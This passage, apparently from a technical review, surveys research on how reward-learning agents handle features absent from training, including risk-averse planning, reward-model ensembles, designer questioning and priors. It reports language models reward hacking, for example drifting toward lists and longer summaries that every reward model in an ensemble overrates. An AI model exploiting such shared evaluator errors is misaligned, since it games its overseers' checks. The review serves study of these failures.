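In a variation, the reward for a wrong answer ranged from −2/9 to −11/9, depending on the digit named. The reward for asking was 0.05 if a signal in the picture showed that help was available and −11/9 if it did not, the same as for the worst wrong answer. The cautious agents learned to use the signal, and never asked about clothing when help was unavailable. But caution also reduced accuracy on familiar pictures. When help was available and the agents planned for one picture at a time, the worst-of-20 agent named only 84% of ordinary digits correctly and asked for help with another 10%, while the agent that planned for the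 average named 99% correctly.

The agents also needed enough data to recognise the safe option. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with slightly noisy rewards and only 1% of the digits (600 pictures). Planning for worse cases then did not make the agents more cautious, because their networks had not learned that asking for help always gives about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, the agents were cautious again, more so than with the full set. Similarly, Rob could safely choose the detour because he already knew what dirt was worth.

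### Driving past obstacles

The last task is closer to Rob's. A car drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. It earns 1 point for every space it moves forward, loses 2 for every ditch space it crosses, and loses points equal to twice its current speed when it hits an obstacle. It can see only two spaces ahead but moves three spaces per step at full speed, so it can enter a space it hasn't seen. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training but appear on the road in the test.

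The agents that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues plot these results but don't give numbers in the text, so the direction of the differences is more certain than their size.

Their explanation works only because some networks carried the penalty for collisions over from the ditch to the road, and the cautious planner took those networks into account. The training data show clearly that driving fast on the road earns a high reward, but they do not show what happens when the car hits something there. If 5% of the networks carry the penalty over, a random draw of 20 includes at least one of them 64% of the time. If only two networks out of 2,000 do, the chance is 2%. If none do, no amount of risk aversion will make the car slow down for an obstacle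 on the road.

The cars had hit obstacles in ditches, so the networks had something to generalise from. Alice's training map has no lava or anything like it, so any network that gives lava a low rating does so by chance, because of its starting weights. Mohammedalamen and colleagues themselves warn that planning for the worst case produces caution only when the agent's beliefs have the right shape.

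The method also took a lot of computation for such small problems, with about 833 hours of processor time spent training the 2,000 driving networks. The planner also requires an exact model of how the world responds to each action.

### Do reward models for language models disagree about new inputs?

The largest body of evidence on ensembles of learned rewards now comes from language models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses to score preferred responses higher, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. As the language model improves, it writes responses unlike those that people judged, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar text. An ensemble of reward models corresponds to Rob's posterior, although this is not inverse reward design because nobody writes a proxy reward by hand.

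In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes. They pretrained five models on general text, each with a different random seed, and then trained each one on the preference data five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For example, medium-sized models that judged summaries averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when picking the best of 16 new responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

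Models from the same pretraining run disagreed less and tended to make the same overestimates. We would expect this in the linear example from models that start with the same w₃. Ensembles from different pretraining runs also gave better results. When the largest models ranked sampled summaries, the summaries with the highest average score from such an ensemble beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

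Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about half, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models in the ensemble favoured these changes, so there was no disagreement among them to reveal the errors.

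Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Our three measurements illustrate one way this can happen. In the training data, people slightly preferred longer summaries. A summary of twice the usual length lies further along a direction that the training data already covers, so it isn't new in the way the third measurement is. Similarly, a cell with measurements (0, 5, 0) is worth 5 under every reward in Rob's posterior, though he has never seen a cell like it.

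More recent work confirms that identically trained reward models differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten small scoring layers to a single language model and trained them on the same data. The layers scored the same responses differently. The gap between the scores of the accepted and rejected responses also varied across layers, so the layers differed by more than a constant offset.

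Disagreement between reward models is a better sign of a bad response when the response is unusual. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one on responses far from the training data (−0.70). They had selected the unusual responses partly because two reward models disagreed about them, so we can't use the second figure to estimate how many bad responses both models would have scored highly.

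Disagreement has still become a standard warning signal. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of reward hacking in reasoning models, uses disagreement among three reward models as a sign of unfamiliar input. But the signal's reliability varies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared methods by how accurate the reward predictions were on the samples each method was most confident about. Ensembles generally beat a random selection of samples, but their advantage was inconsistent across three datasets.

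*RewardUQ* found that the model's size and starting point affected results more than other design choices, and recommends starting from a model already tuned to judge responses. That may well improve accuracy and calibration on the kind of data it tested. But if all members of an ensemble build on the same tuned model, they share whatever that model fails to represent. If its internal features make a new danger look like a blend of familiar responses, none of the scoring layers on top can recover the difference, just as Rob can't when he sees only labels.

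### Errors that an ensemble cannot see

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the most precise account of this limit. Leaving aside constant offsets, we can write the score that judge j gives to a response as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and u_j is the judge's own error. Averaging many judges shrinks the contribution of the u_j but leaves c untouched. Disagreement is the reverse, since c cancels when we subtract one judge's score from another's.

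No calculation on the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If we raise a response's quality q and lower its shared error c by the same amount, every score stays the same. A response that all the judges overrate by 3 points therefore gets the same scores as an accurately rated one that is 3 points better. Likewise, when the posterior samples all value lava at 0.55, we can't tell from the samples alone whether that value is wrong.

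The formula for how much a panel of judges is worth comes from survey statistics. If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In one set of tests, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If we apply the formula for equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that random mistakes by that judge look like errors shared by the whole panel.

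They also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked. A small language model produced 32 attempts at each of 120 problems, and the reward models were used to choose one attempt per problem. Choosing by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, which was selected on separate data. Most problems had no correct attempt among the 32. Taking the lowest of the five scores, the closest match to Rob's worst-case rule, was not clearly better than taking the average. The models and the test were small, so this is weak evidence about larger systems, but the algebra of shared errors holds at any size.

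Training more networks on Alice's lava-free data can therefore help Rob estimate more accurately how much such networks disagree, but it cannot reveal an error that they all make. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error requires either extra assumptions or information from outside the panel, such as an exact check of the answer. For Rob, the obvious source of outside information is Alice.

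## Can the agent learn about the unseen feature by asking?

If Rob knows equally little about lava and a pot of gold, he can't determine which to approach using any planning rule, but Alice can tell him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end their discussion of the gold by predicting that follow-up questions to the designer, based on the posterior, will be key to dealing with misspecified objectives. Such a question can teach Rob about lava only if Alice's answer depends on what lava is worth to her.

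### Choosing between reward functions

Mindermann and colleagues built a method on this prediction, active inverse reward design, which replaces the single proxy with a series of questions. In each question, Alice picks from a small set of reward functions the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its posterior with the same designer model as before, treating the functions in the set as the only proxies she could have written. The normalising constant is easy to compute because it is now a sum of only a few terms.

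Small sets also reveal preferences that a single proxy does not. In the flight-booking example, Alice's proxy shows only that the $7 non-stop flight is the best one available. To learn how she feels about overnight flights, the agent asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One would make it book a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she picks the second reward, and the agent learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

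The agent chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$I = H[a] - E_w\big[H[a \mid w]\big]$$

Here a is Alice's answer, w is a possible true reward drawn from the posterior, and H is entropy in bits. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her true reward, because Alice sometimes answers inconsistently. A good question has an answer that the agent can't predict now but could predict if it knew her true reward.

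In another form of question, Alice sets the weights of a few features herself, as if moving sliders, while the agent fixes the rest.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight booking, with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a 10×10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. A simulated designer answered 20 questions about one training environment, and the agent then used the average of its posterior to plan in 100 new environments. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better plans than full inverse reward design. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results substantially.

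The method could also learn a complicated true reward, with hundreds of interactions between features, from questions about simple linear rewards. But when the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was also linear, it became confident and still planned badly. In all these tests, the new environments had the same features as the training environments.

### A question about lava on a map without lava

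Suppose Rob offers Alice K reward functions, and the k-th leads to feature counts φ_k on the training map. The probability that she picks it is

$$P(a = k \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_k\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_j\right)}$$

If the map has no lava, the lava weight doesn't affect Alice's answers, just as it didn't affect the proxy. So given the other weights, Rob can't learn anything about lava from her answers, however many questions he asks.

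Suppose Rob asks the obvious question, offering Alice two rewards that differ only in their lava weight, −50 in one and 0 in the other. Both lead to the same route on the training map, so Alice chooses at random. The first term of the information gain, Rob's uncertainty about her answer, is therefore 1 bit. The second term, the uncertainty he would still have if he knew her true reward, is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero. An agent that used only the first term would rate this question highly. Mindermann and colleagues include the second term to avoid questions whose answers are mostly noise.

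An agent that follows their rule therefore has no reason to ask about lava, and spends its questions on dirt and grass.

A real Alice might set a slider labelled "lava" to −50 without looking at any map. Mindermann and colleagues allow for designers who set weights directly, but their update interprets every answer through the behaviour it produces in training, so it would discard her number. To use the number, Rob would need a different model of how she answers, such as one in which she reports each weight with some random error.

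Rob can instead show her a map that contains lava. The earlier map has one lava cell and a detour worth −0.5. With β = 5 and equal probabilities for lava weights of −1, 0 and +1, Rob can expect to gain 0.66 bits by offering her one reward that leads across the lava and one that leads around it. He would need 1.58 bits to be certain of the weight.

Rob can also vary the detour to find out how bad lava is. Suppose he knows that the penalty for crossing a lava cell is between 0 and 64, and that Alice always picks the better route. He first shows her a map where the detour has a penalty of 32. If she takes the detour, he tries 48 next. Otherwise he tries 16. Six such questions narrow the lava penalty to a range of 1.

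### Showing the designer new environments

Mindermann and colleagues suggest choosing the environment as well as the question. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed this idea for designers who revise a reward whenever it fails. In their method, the robot looks for failures so that the designer doesn't have to wait for them to turn up. It draws candidate environments from a large collection, estimates how much it would learn from the designer's next reward in each, and shows her the most informative one. She then writes a reward, either for that environment alone or for all those she has seen so far.

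The test task was a simulated car merging into the left lane, with a reward made of six features, such as speed and distance to other vehicles. The environments differed in where the other cars and the traffic cones started. With simulated designers, the method led to better driving in held-out environments than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded roads were often less useful because earlier rewards already handled them. In one of the revealing cases, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

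He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They counted how often cars using those rewards broke any of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Letting the robot choose the environments led to the fewest violations on average, though they do not give the counts in the text.

In some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly missed an obstacle or another vehicle. A search for violations of known rules would not have found these cases, and Alice would not have included lava in her list of rules.

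However, the robot can only propose environments from its collection, which include lava only if somebody put it in Alice's simulator. He and Dragan say the method works best when the collection covers everything the robot will meet, and that otherwise the robot may still fail in unanticipated ways after deployment. Their experiments tested new arrangements of cars and cones but no new kinds of object.

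They do describe what to do when a designer adds a feature partway through. Suppose Alice sees a puddle on a proposed map and adds a puddle feature. The robot goes back to all her earlier proxies, counts the puddles on the routes they produced, and recomputes the posterior with the longer list of features. If the earlier maps had no puddles, the robot learns nothing about puddles from her earlier proxies.

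If those maps did have puddles that nobody was measuring, the calculation can go wrong. The published formula compares each old proxy with all the rewards that the longer list allows, including rewards that penalise puddles, which Alice could not have written at the time. An old route through a puddle would then count as evidence that she doesn't mind puddles. The robot should compare each old proxy only with the proxies she could have written then.

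### Asking about environments the robot has met

Deployment is another source of new environments. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot store the environments it encounters until it has a batch, and then ask about them. The robot picks one set of reward functions for the whole batch, and the designer chooses among them separately for each environment. The posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. Until the robot has learned enough, a risk-averse planner keeps it cautious.

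The test world was a 12×12 grid with walls and goals, and each cell had a list of features. A simulated designer supplied the answers. Liampas measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a planner that knew the true reward. He counted each answer for one environment as one inference.

| Set-up | Inferences needed |
|---|---|
| One environment (the earlier method) | near-optimal after about 50, true reward never fully identified |
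| 4 batches of 5 environments, 5 questions per batch | 30 |
| 11 batches of 5 environments, 1 question per batch | 15 |
| 4 batches of 10 environments, 3 questions per batch | 10 |
| 6 batches of 5 environments, 2 questions per batch, new features in each batch | about 40 |

The robot learned more from one question about many environments than from many questions about a single environment. In the last row, the environments in each batch contained features that had been zero in all earlier batches. The robot needed only a few more inferences than when all features were present from the start, and Liampas concludes that the robot adapts quickly to unforeseen features.

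That conclusion may be too strong. Each batch in the last row supplied ten inferences, so the robot reached its best performance after about four batches, when two sets of features had yet to appear. The paper doesn't explain how the robot could act well before encountering them. Perhaps those features made little difference on the test maps.

The prior may also have linked old and new features. The robot chooses among a fixed set of possible true rewards. Mindermann and colleagues created theirs by random sampling, and if Liampas did the same, the robot could infer the weights of features it had never seen. Suppose Rob's list has 1,000 random rewards, with each weight between −1 and 1. If training narrows the grass weight to a range of 0.02, about ten rewards remain. If it narrows the dirt weight equally, usually only the true reward is left, and Rob becomes certain of its lava weight without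 ever having seen lava. He is right in a simulation because the true reward came from his list, but a real designer's reward would not be on the list, so Rob would be certain of an arbitrary lava weight.

The robot's feature list also included the "new" features from the beginning, each with its own weight. The experiment therefore corresponds to the version of Lavaland with a lava indicator.

Because the robot waits for a full batch, it must rely on caution alone to avoid the first lava it meets. Suppose each of five maps offers our usual choice between one lava cell and a detour worth −0.5. On each map, Rob draws 10 new samples from a uniform prior on −1 to 1 and plans for the worst one. His probability of avoiding the lava is 0.94 on any one map but only 0.75 on all five, and a longer wait lowers the overall probability further.

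More caution during the wait also has drawbacks. Liampas found that cautious robots tended to stay near the start and miss the goal. He warns that a robot with a very large penalty on uncertainty could even prefer a harmful action if it was sure of that action's reward and unsure of the rewards of all the others.

Answering for every environment is also a lot of work. Liampas tried letting the designer give one answer for the whole batch, based on total reward, but the posterior then never converged to a single reward function.

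### Input that no available reward explains

Rob might also infer from the way people treat him that he lacks a feature. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describe robots that use a person's input to infer both the reward and how well any reward they can represent explains that input. If even the best of these rewards explains the input poorly, the robot may be missing something the person cares about.

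Suppose Rob has features only for dirt and target, and Alice is watching as he drives towards a lava cell. She takes the controls and steers him around it, through extra dirt that lowers the reward by 0.5. Every reward that fits his training makes this detour a mistake. Rob starts out 90% sure that she is a careful driver, with β = 5, and gives a 10% chance to β = 0, which would mean that she steers at random. A careful driver with no reason for the detour would take it 8% of the time, and a random one 50%. Rob's probability that she is steering at random therefore rises to 42% after one such correction, 83% after two and 97% after three.

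Rob should treat the low β as a warning that a feature may be missing, rather than conclude that Alice is a bad driver. Bobu and Peng list three possible responses: ignore her input, learn from it in proportion to how well Rob can explain it, or stop and ask her to teach the missing feature.

The alarm is hard to interpret because a clumsy person would set it off too. More data would separate the two cases, but a robot that has to respond at once may have only a few corrections. The alarm can also fail to sound. A robot with a very flexible set of features may find a reward that fits Alice's detours for the wrong reason, such as a penalty on one of its 50 raw measurements. Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion and note that only further input that the wrong explanation cannot fit will expose it.

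Bobu and Peng recommend teaching a new feature with a "feature trace", in which the person guides the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. Alice might start Rob on the lava and lead him away from it. Giving the robot a number for each of many states would be tedious, and people are imprecise at it. A trace instead orders the states by how strong the feature is, so ten states along one trace give 45 comparisons for training a neural network. Bobu and Peng report that traces led to rewards that generalised better, with far less human effort.

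A trace teaches Rob to measure lava, but not what weight Alice gives it. He would then be in the same position as the robot with a lava indicator, and he could begin to ask about that weight.

### Features that people teach badly

Other methods assume that the robot has the right features and look for the ones its teacher neglected. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. Someone concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass a laptop at very different distances each time. The robot cannot tell from this whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

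The robot uses this variation to find the neglected features. It simulates many demonstrators, some who attend to a given feature and some who ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each case. It then finds the set of ignored features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations. It tells the person which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It uses the new demonstrations mainly to learn about that feature and relies on the original ones for the others.

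A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five targeted ones. Asking for targeted demonstrations recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features, though how much faster depended on which features were missing.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. The robot either gave no guidance, first performed the task as it had learned it, or named the neglected feature. The table shows how much three new demonstrations changed the quality of the arm's behaviour, on a scale where the worst and best available movements differ by 1.

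| What the robot did before asking | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Performed the task | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The improvement was small and depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, those that followed an explanation also made the arm worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which feature each demonstration was about.

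This detector would probably miss lava. Suppose three demonstrations pass the laptop at 10, 40 and 25 centimetres. The distance varies widely, so the robot asks about it. But three demonstrations on Alice's map all contain no lava cells, so the count doesn't vary at all, and the detector treats low variation as a sign that a feature was taught well. Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant during training as one cause of poor teaching, but their test looks for features that vary too much.

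Inverse reward design avoids this mistake because Rob knows the training map as well as the behaviour on it, so he can see that no route there could have contained lava. A detector based on variation would also need to check whether the feature could have varied.

### A belief built feature by feature

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, uses the diagnosis to ask easier questions. In the first method, people who had neglected a feature had to demonstrate it. In the follow-up, the robot shows two movements and asks which is better.

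The usual approach is to start from the posterior that the demonstrations produced. But that posterior can be confidently wrong about neglected features, and the robot then spends its first questions correcting it. Merker and colleagues instead rebuild the belief one group of features at a time:

| Feature | Centre of the new belief | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | the weight learned from demonstrations | as learned |
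| Poorly taught | zero | flat |
| Irrelevant to the task | zero | narrow |

A language model labels which features are irrelevant. The robot then chooses questions by information gain. Since nearly all its uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, it picks pairs of movements that differ in those features. It can also tell the person which feature to look at.

The simulations used two scenes, each with four features that mattered and four irrelevant objects. In one, a robot arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person, and in the other it carries coffee past a laptop and a person. For each scene, Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 movements and set some aside for testing. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the features, then answered questions according to the true reward. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test movements that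 the robot rated highest.

Over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the rebuilt belief scored on average 13.0% better than the usual approach after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better guide to what the method adds, since the 30.8% comes from a single configuration.

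The quality of the rebuilt belief depends on how accurately the robot diagnoses which features were poorly taught. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it threw away good information and behaved worse at first.

Telling the simulated person to look only at the neglected feature helped at first, but when there was just one such feature, performance peaked early and then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature, but not how to trade it off against the others. Because the total length of the weight vector was limited, the other weights shrank as that feature's weight grew. The same kind of link between weights let Rob draw conclusions about lava from grass.

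In the user study, 12 people answered ten questions on each of two coffee tasks under four conditions, with and without the rebuilt belief and with and without the explanation. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together improved it more. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not significantly prefer having explanations, and some wanted to balance all the features themselves. Merker and colleagues also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would not have in practice.

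If Rob put lava in the poorly taught group, his belief about it would be flat and centred on zero. That is a good starting point for asking questions but a bad one for driving, because a robot that plans for the average, as these robots did, treats lava as neutral until somebody answers. Merker and colleagues also point out that comparing two movements reveals nothing about a feature if the movements do not differ in that feature, so Rob would still need to show Alice movements that cross lava.

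### What Rob needs before he can ask

Except for Bobu and Peng's proposals, these methods all choose questions from a list of features that somebody has already supplied, or wait for the designer to extend that list. The lava from earlier, for example, has measurements halfway between those of dirt and the target. Rob is certain that it is worth 0.55, so he has nothing to ask. Even if Alice told him that she would take a long detour to avoid it, he would realise that he needs a new feature only if he checked how well he could explain her preference.

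Alice also has to recognise the danger when Rob shows it to her. If Rob draws his question from labels and has labelled the lava "grass", the picture will show her grass. Simulated designers cannot miss the danger in this way, because they answer from the true reward. In both user studies by Merker and colleagues, participants heard in advance that the arm should stay away from the laptop and from people. The experts in He and Dragan's study come closest to noticing a problem nobody had told them about, since some of the driving they objected to broke none of the rules.

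The robot also has to ask before it causes harm. Merker and colleagues showed their movements in simulation because it is unsafe to let a real arm perform whatever movement would be most informative. A safety filter would remove the bad movements that the robot needs to ask about. Rob has the same problem if his only way to show Alice lava is to drive across it.

If Rob has encountered lava and can stop safely, he still has to decide whether a question is worth Alice's time. Suppose the detour around the single lava cell has a reward of −0.5, and Rob's prior over the lava weight is uniform from −1 to 1. If Alice tells him the true weight, he crosses when it is above −0.5 and otherwise takes the detour, so his expected reward with her answer is 0.0625. A cautious Rob who would have taken the detour gains 0.5625 by asking. A risk-neutral Rob would have crossed with an expected reward of 0,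 so he gains only 0.0625. If interrupting Alice reduces the reward by 0.1, the cautious Rob asks and the risk-neutral Rob crosses without asking.

With the earlier prior that runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, no answer a risk-neutral Rob considers possible would change his route. Asking is therefore worth nothing to him, and he crosses without asking even if Alice is standing next to him.

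## Where could a better prior come from?

If Rob's prior is too narrow, he may cross lava without asking Alice, and her proxy can't correct the prior. Researchers have proposed several other sources for beliefs about features that nobody taught him, and each would lead him to a different view of lava.

### Priors that try to express ignorance

The least ambitious proposal is a prior that favours nothing. Ramachandran and Amir's prior is uniform over rewards, but Lazzati and Metelli prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that it is biased over policies. If we draw a reward at random from this prior, some policies are more likely than others to be the best one.

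The proof uses an environment with two states. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second. It can never leave the second state, where it has two available actions. If the agent cares mainly about the long run, it should stay in the first state only when staying has the highest reward of the three actions it could repeat forever. Under the uniform prior, each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so moving is better with probability 2/3. The environment has four deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. The two that stay in the first state are optimal with probability 1/6 each, and the two that move are optimal with probability 1/3 each, whereas an unbiased prior would give each policy 1/4.

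This bias would give Rob a reason to cross lava if there were several kinds of unfamiliar ground on the other side, and that reason has nothing to do with Alice. Some people would still call this common sense, since a place with more things to do is more likely to contain the best one. Lazzati and Metelli show that the bias disappears on average over environments with random dynamics, but Rob has to act on one particular map.

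Their alternative prior limits the values and advantages that result from a reward, instead of the reward itself. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for a worse one. The prior is uniform over all rewards that keep the optimal values and advantages within fixed bounds, with a correction factor in the bound on values. They prove that under this prior every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal, whatever the environment. They also prove matching results for two models of experts who make random mistakes.

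However, the guarantee covers only the environment that defines the prior. An appendix gives a counterexample in which both actions leave the agent in place during training, and each is best with probability 1/2. In the new environment, one of these actions leads to a different state. If we set the bounds on values and advantages to 1 and 2, the probability that staying is best drops to 1/3. Rob has the same problem because he meets lava on a different map from the one Alice used.

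### What the average reward implies for unvisited cells

Lazzati and Metelli's agent learns from demonstrations. It plans for the average, or centroid, of all the rewards in their prior that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. If the expert always acts optimally, the centroid has a simple formula after rescaling:

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there} \\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes another action} \\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visits } s \end{cases}$$

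Here A is the number of available actions. The value 1/A makes sense because any of the A actions could be the one the expert would take in an unvisited state, so each has a 1/A chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0.

In their simulations, the agent has five actions, so every action in a cell the expert never visited earns 0.2. Suppose Rob learns in this way from a demonstration that never enters lava. A shortcut across three lava cells earns him 0.6. A detour over five familiar cells earns 5 if he can copy the expert's moves all the way, so he avoids the lava. But it earns 0 if he has to drive in directions the expert never took, and then he crosses the lava. The lava's danger doesn't affect these rewards, because the formula treats each cell separately and doesn't include terrain. A patch of ordinary dirt that the expert happened to miss also earns 0.2.

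For experts who make random mistakes, the centroid depends on the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. The formulas assume that the expert visits every state, so they do not cover lava. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the algorithms that estimate these centroids from limited data assign unvisited states the logarithm of a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, each step on lava earns about −4.6, compared with 0 for an action the expert always takes. Rob would now make a long detour, even though we changed only the model of the expert's mistakes and gave him no new information about lava.

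Lazzati and Metelli use their prior as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic planning, and do not claim that real experts' rewards follow it. They show that purely pessimistic planning also needs a bound on the rewards. In one of their examples with unbounded rewards, every policy could be infinitely worse than the best one, so comparing worst cases cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Choosing the bound requires a judgement about how bad the unknown can be.

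### Learning from other tasks

People can often guess what someone wants from very little evidence because they have watched others pursue similar goals. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give a machine the same advantage. Their example is a home robot whose destination changes from task to task but which should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people.

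Their method needs a collection of earlier tasks, each with demonstrations by an expert. The reward function is a neural network with parameters θ. For each task, the algorithm sets some demonstrations aside and adjusts the parameters by a step of gradient descent to fit the rest. It then checks how well the adjusted reward explains the demonstrations it set aside, and changes θ to improve that result across all tasks:

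$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\right)$$

L is small when the reward makes the demonstrations probable, and α is the step size. The aim is to find a starting point θ from which a few demonstrations are enough to learn a new task, so θ itself does not have to be a good reward for any task. This starting point works like a prior because a few small steps cannot take the reward very far from it. Xu and colleagues report that the method learned rewards from raw images in two domains and was substantially more data-efficient than existing methods.

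If the reward is linear, the gradient for the lava weight is the difference between the amount of lava on the routes Rob currently plans and the amount in the demonstrations. On a lava-free map both amounts are zero, so Rob keeps the lava weight he started with. If some of the earlier tasks contained lava and the experts drove around it, that weight will probably be negative, and even a risk-neutral Rob may take the detour. If none of the earlier tasks contained lava, the gradient was zero throughout them, and the weight is still the random number the algorithm began with.

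Like most methods for learning across tasks, this one assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose the earlier tasks all involved delivery robots, but Alice is building a heat-resistant probe to collect lava samples. The learned prior would keep her probe away from the lava, and a training map without lava could not correct that prior.

A small number of earlier tasks also leaves room for doubt. If all ten earlier designers disliked lava, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too. The rule assumes a uniform prior over the share of designers who dislike lava, so we still rely on an ignorance prior, but one level up, where the ten observations can reduce its influence.

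### What people have already arranged

Rob might also learn from the place where he starts work. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually lived or worked in an environment before a robot arrives, and have already shaped it to suit themselves.

In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it should not break the vase in the middle of the room. The robot sees that the vase is intact. It considers the routes Alice could have taken before it arrived, and asks how likely each possible reward would have made her to leave the room in this state:

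$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} P(\text{past},\, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds, and θ now stands for Alice's reward weights. Suppose Alice has crossed the room once and had two equally short routes, one of which would have broken the vase. Using made-up numbers, say the vase would survive with probability 0.5 if she didn't care about it and 0.99 if she did. If the robot starts with even odds that she cares, finding the vase intact raises that probability to 0.66. If the vase is intact after ten crossings, the probability rises to 0.999.

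The robot adds the reward it has inferred to the one Alice specified, with a constant that sets the balance between them. In small grid worlds, Shah and colleagues found that this robot reached the door without breaking the vase. But it would walk over a carpet. Walking on a carpet leaves no trace, so the room would look the same whether or not Alice minded, and its state is no evidence about her preference.

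Lava is more like the carpet than the vase. If people could drive over lava without changing it, Rob could not tell from its appearance whether they do. He would need other evidence, such as a worn track that bends around the lava.

Even a fragile object's survival is uninformative if Alice would never have gone near it. In another test, the vase stood far from any sensible route for her but directly on the robot's route. It would have survived whether or not she cared, so the robot, which knew where Alice had started, inferred a weight close to zero and broke it. If the robot instead considers all possible starting points, some of them would have taken her past the vase, so the vase's survival becomes evidence that she cared.

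If the starting state contains no vase and Alice could never have broken one, the weight on broken vases cancels out, just as the lava weight did on Alice's training map. The method can therefore help Rob only if lava is already present where he starts work and people have had the chance to leave signs of how they treat it. On a map that nobody has visited, he would keep his original prior.

Some traces also have more than one explanation. In a test with a toy train, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because either preference would have left the room looking nearly the same. Similarly, people may have left no tracks near the lava because it is dangerous, or because they wanted nothing there.

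The method also needs hand-coded features and a model of how the world changes. Without that model, the robot could not infer which parts of the scene result from human choices.

### Common knowledge from a language model

A language model has read about lava even if Alice never thought of it. As described earlier, Merker and colleagues use a language model to pick out features that are irrelevant to a task and hold their weights close to zero. They put the question about each feature to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, ten times. The prompt describes the task and lists all the features. If most of the ten answers are "irrelevant", the feature's weight gets a normal prior centred on zero. The precision of that prior, which is one divided by its variance, is

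$$\lambda = c\,\tilde\tau$$

where c is the share of answers that said "irrelevant" and τ̃ is the median precision of the weights that the demonstrations taught well.

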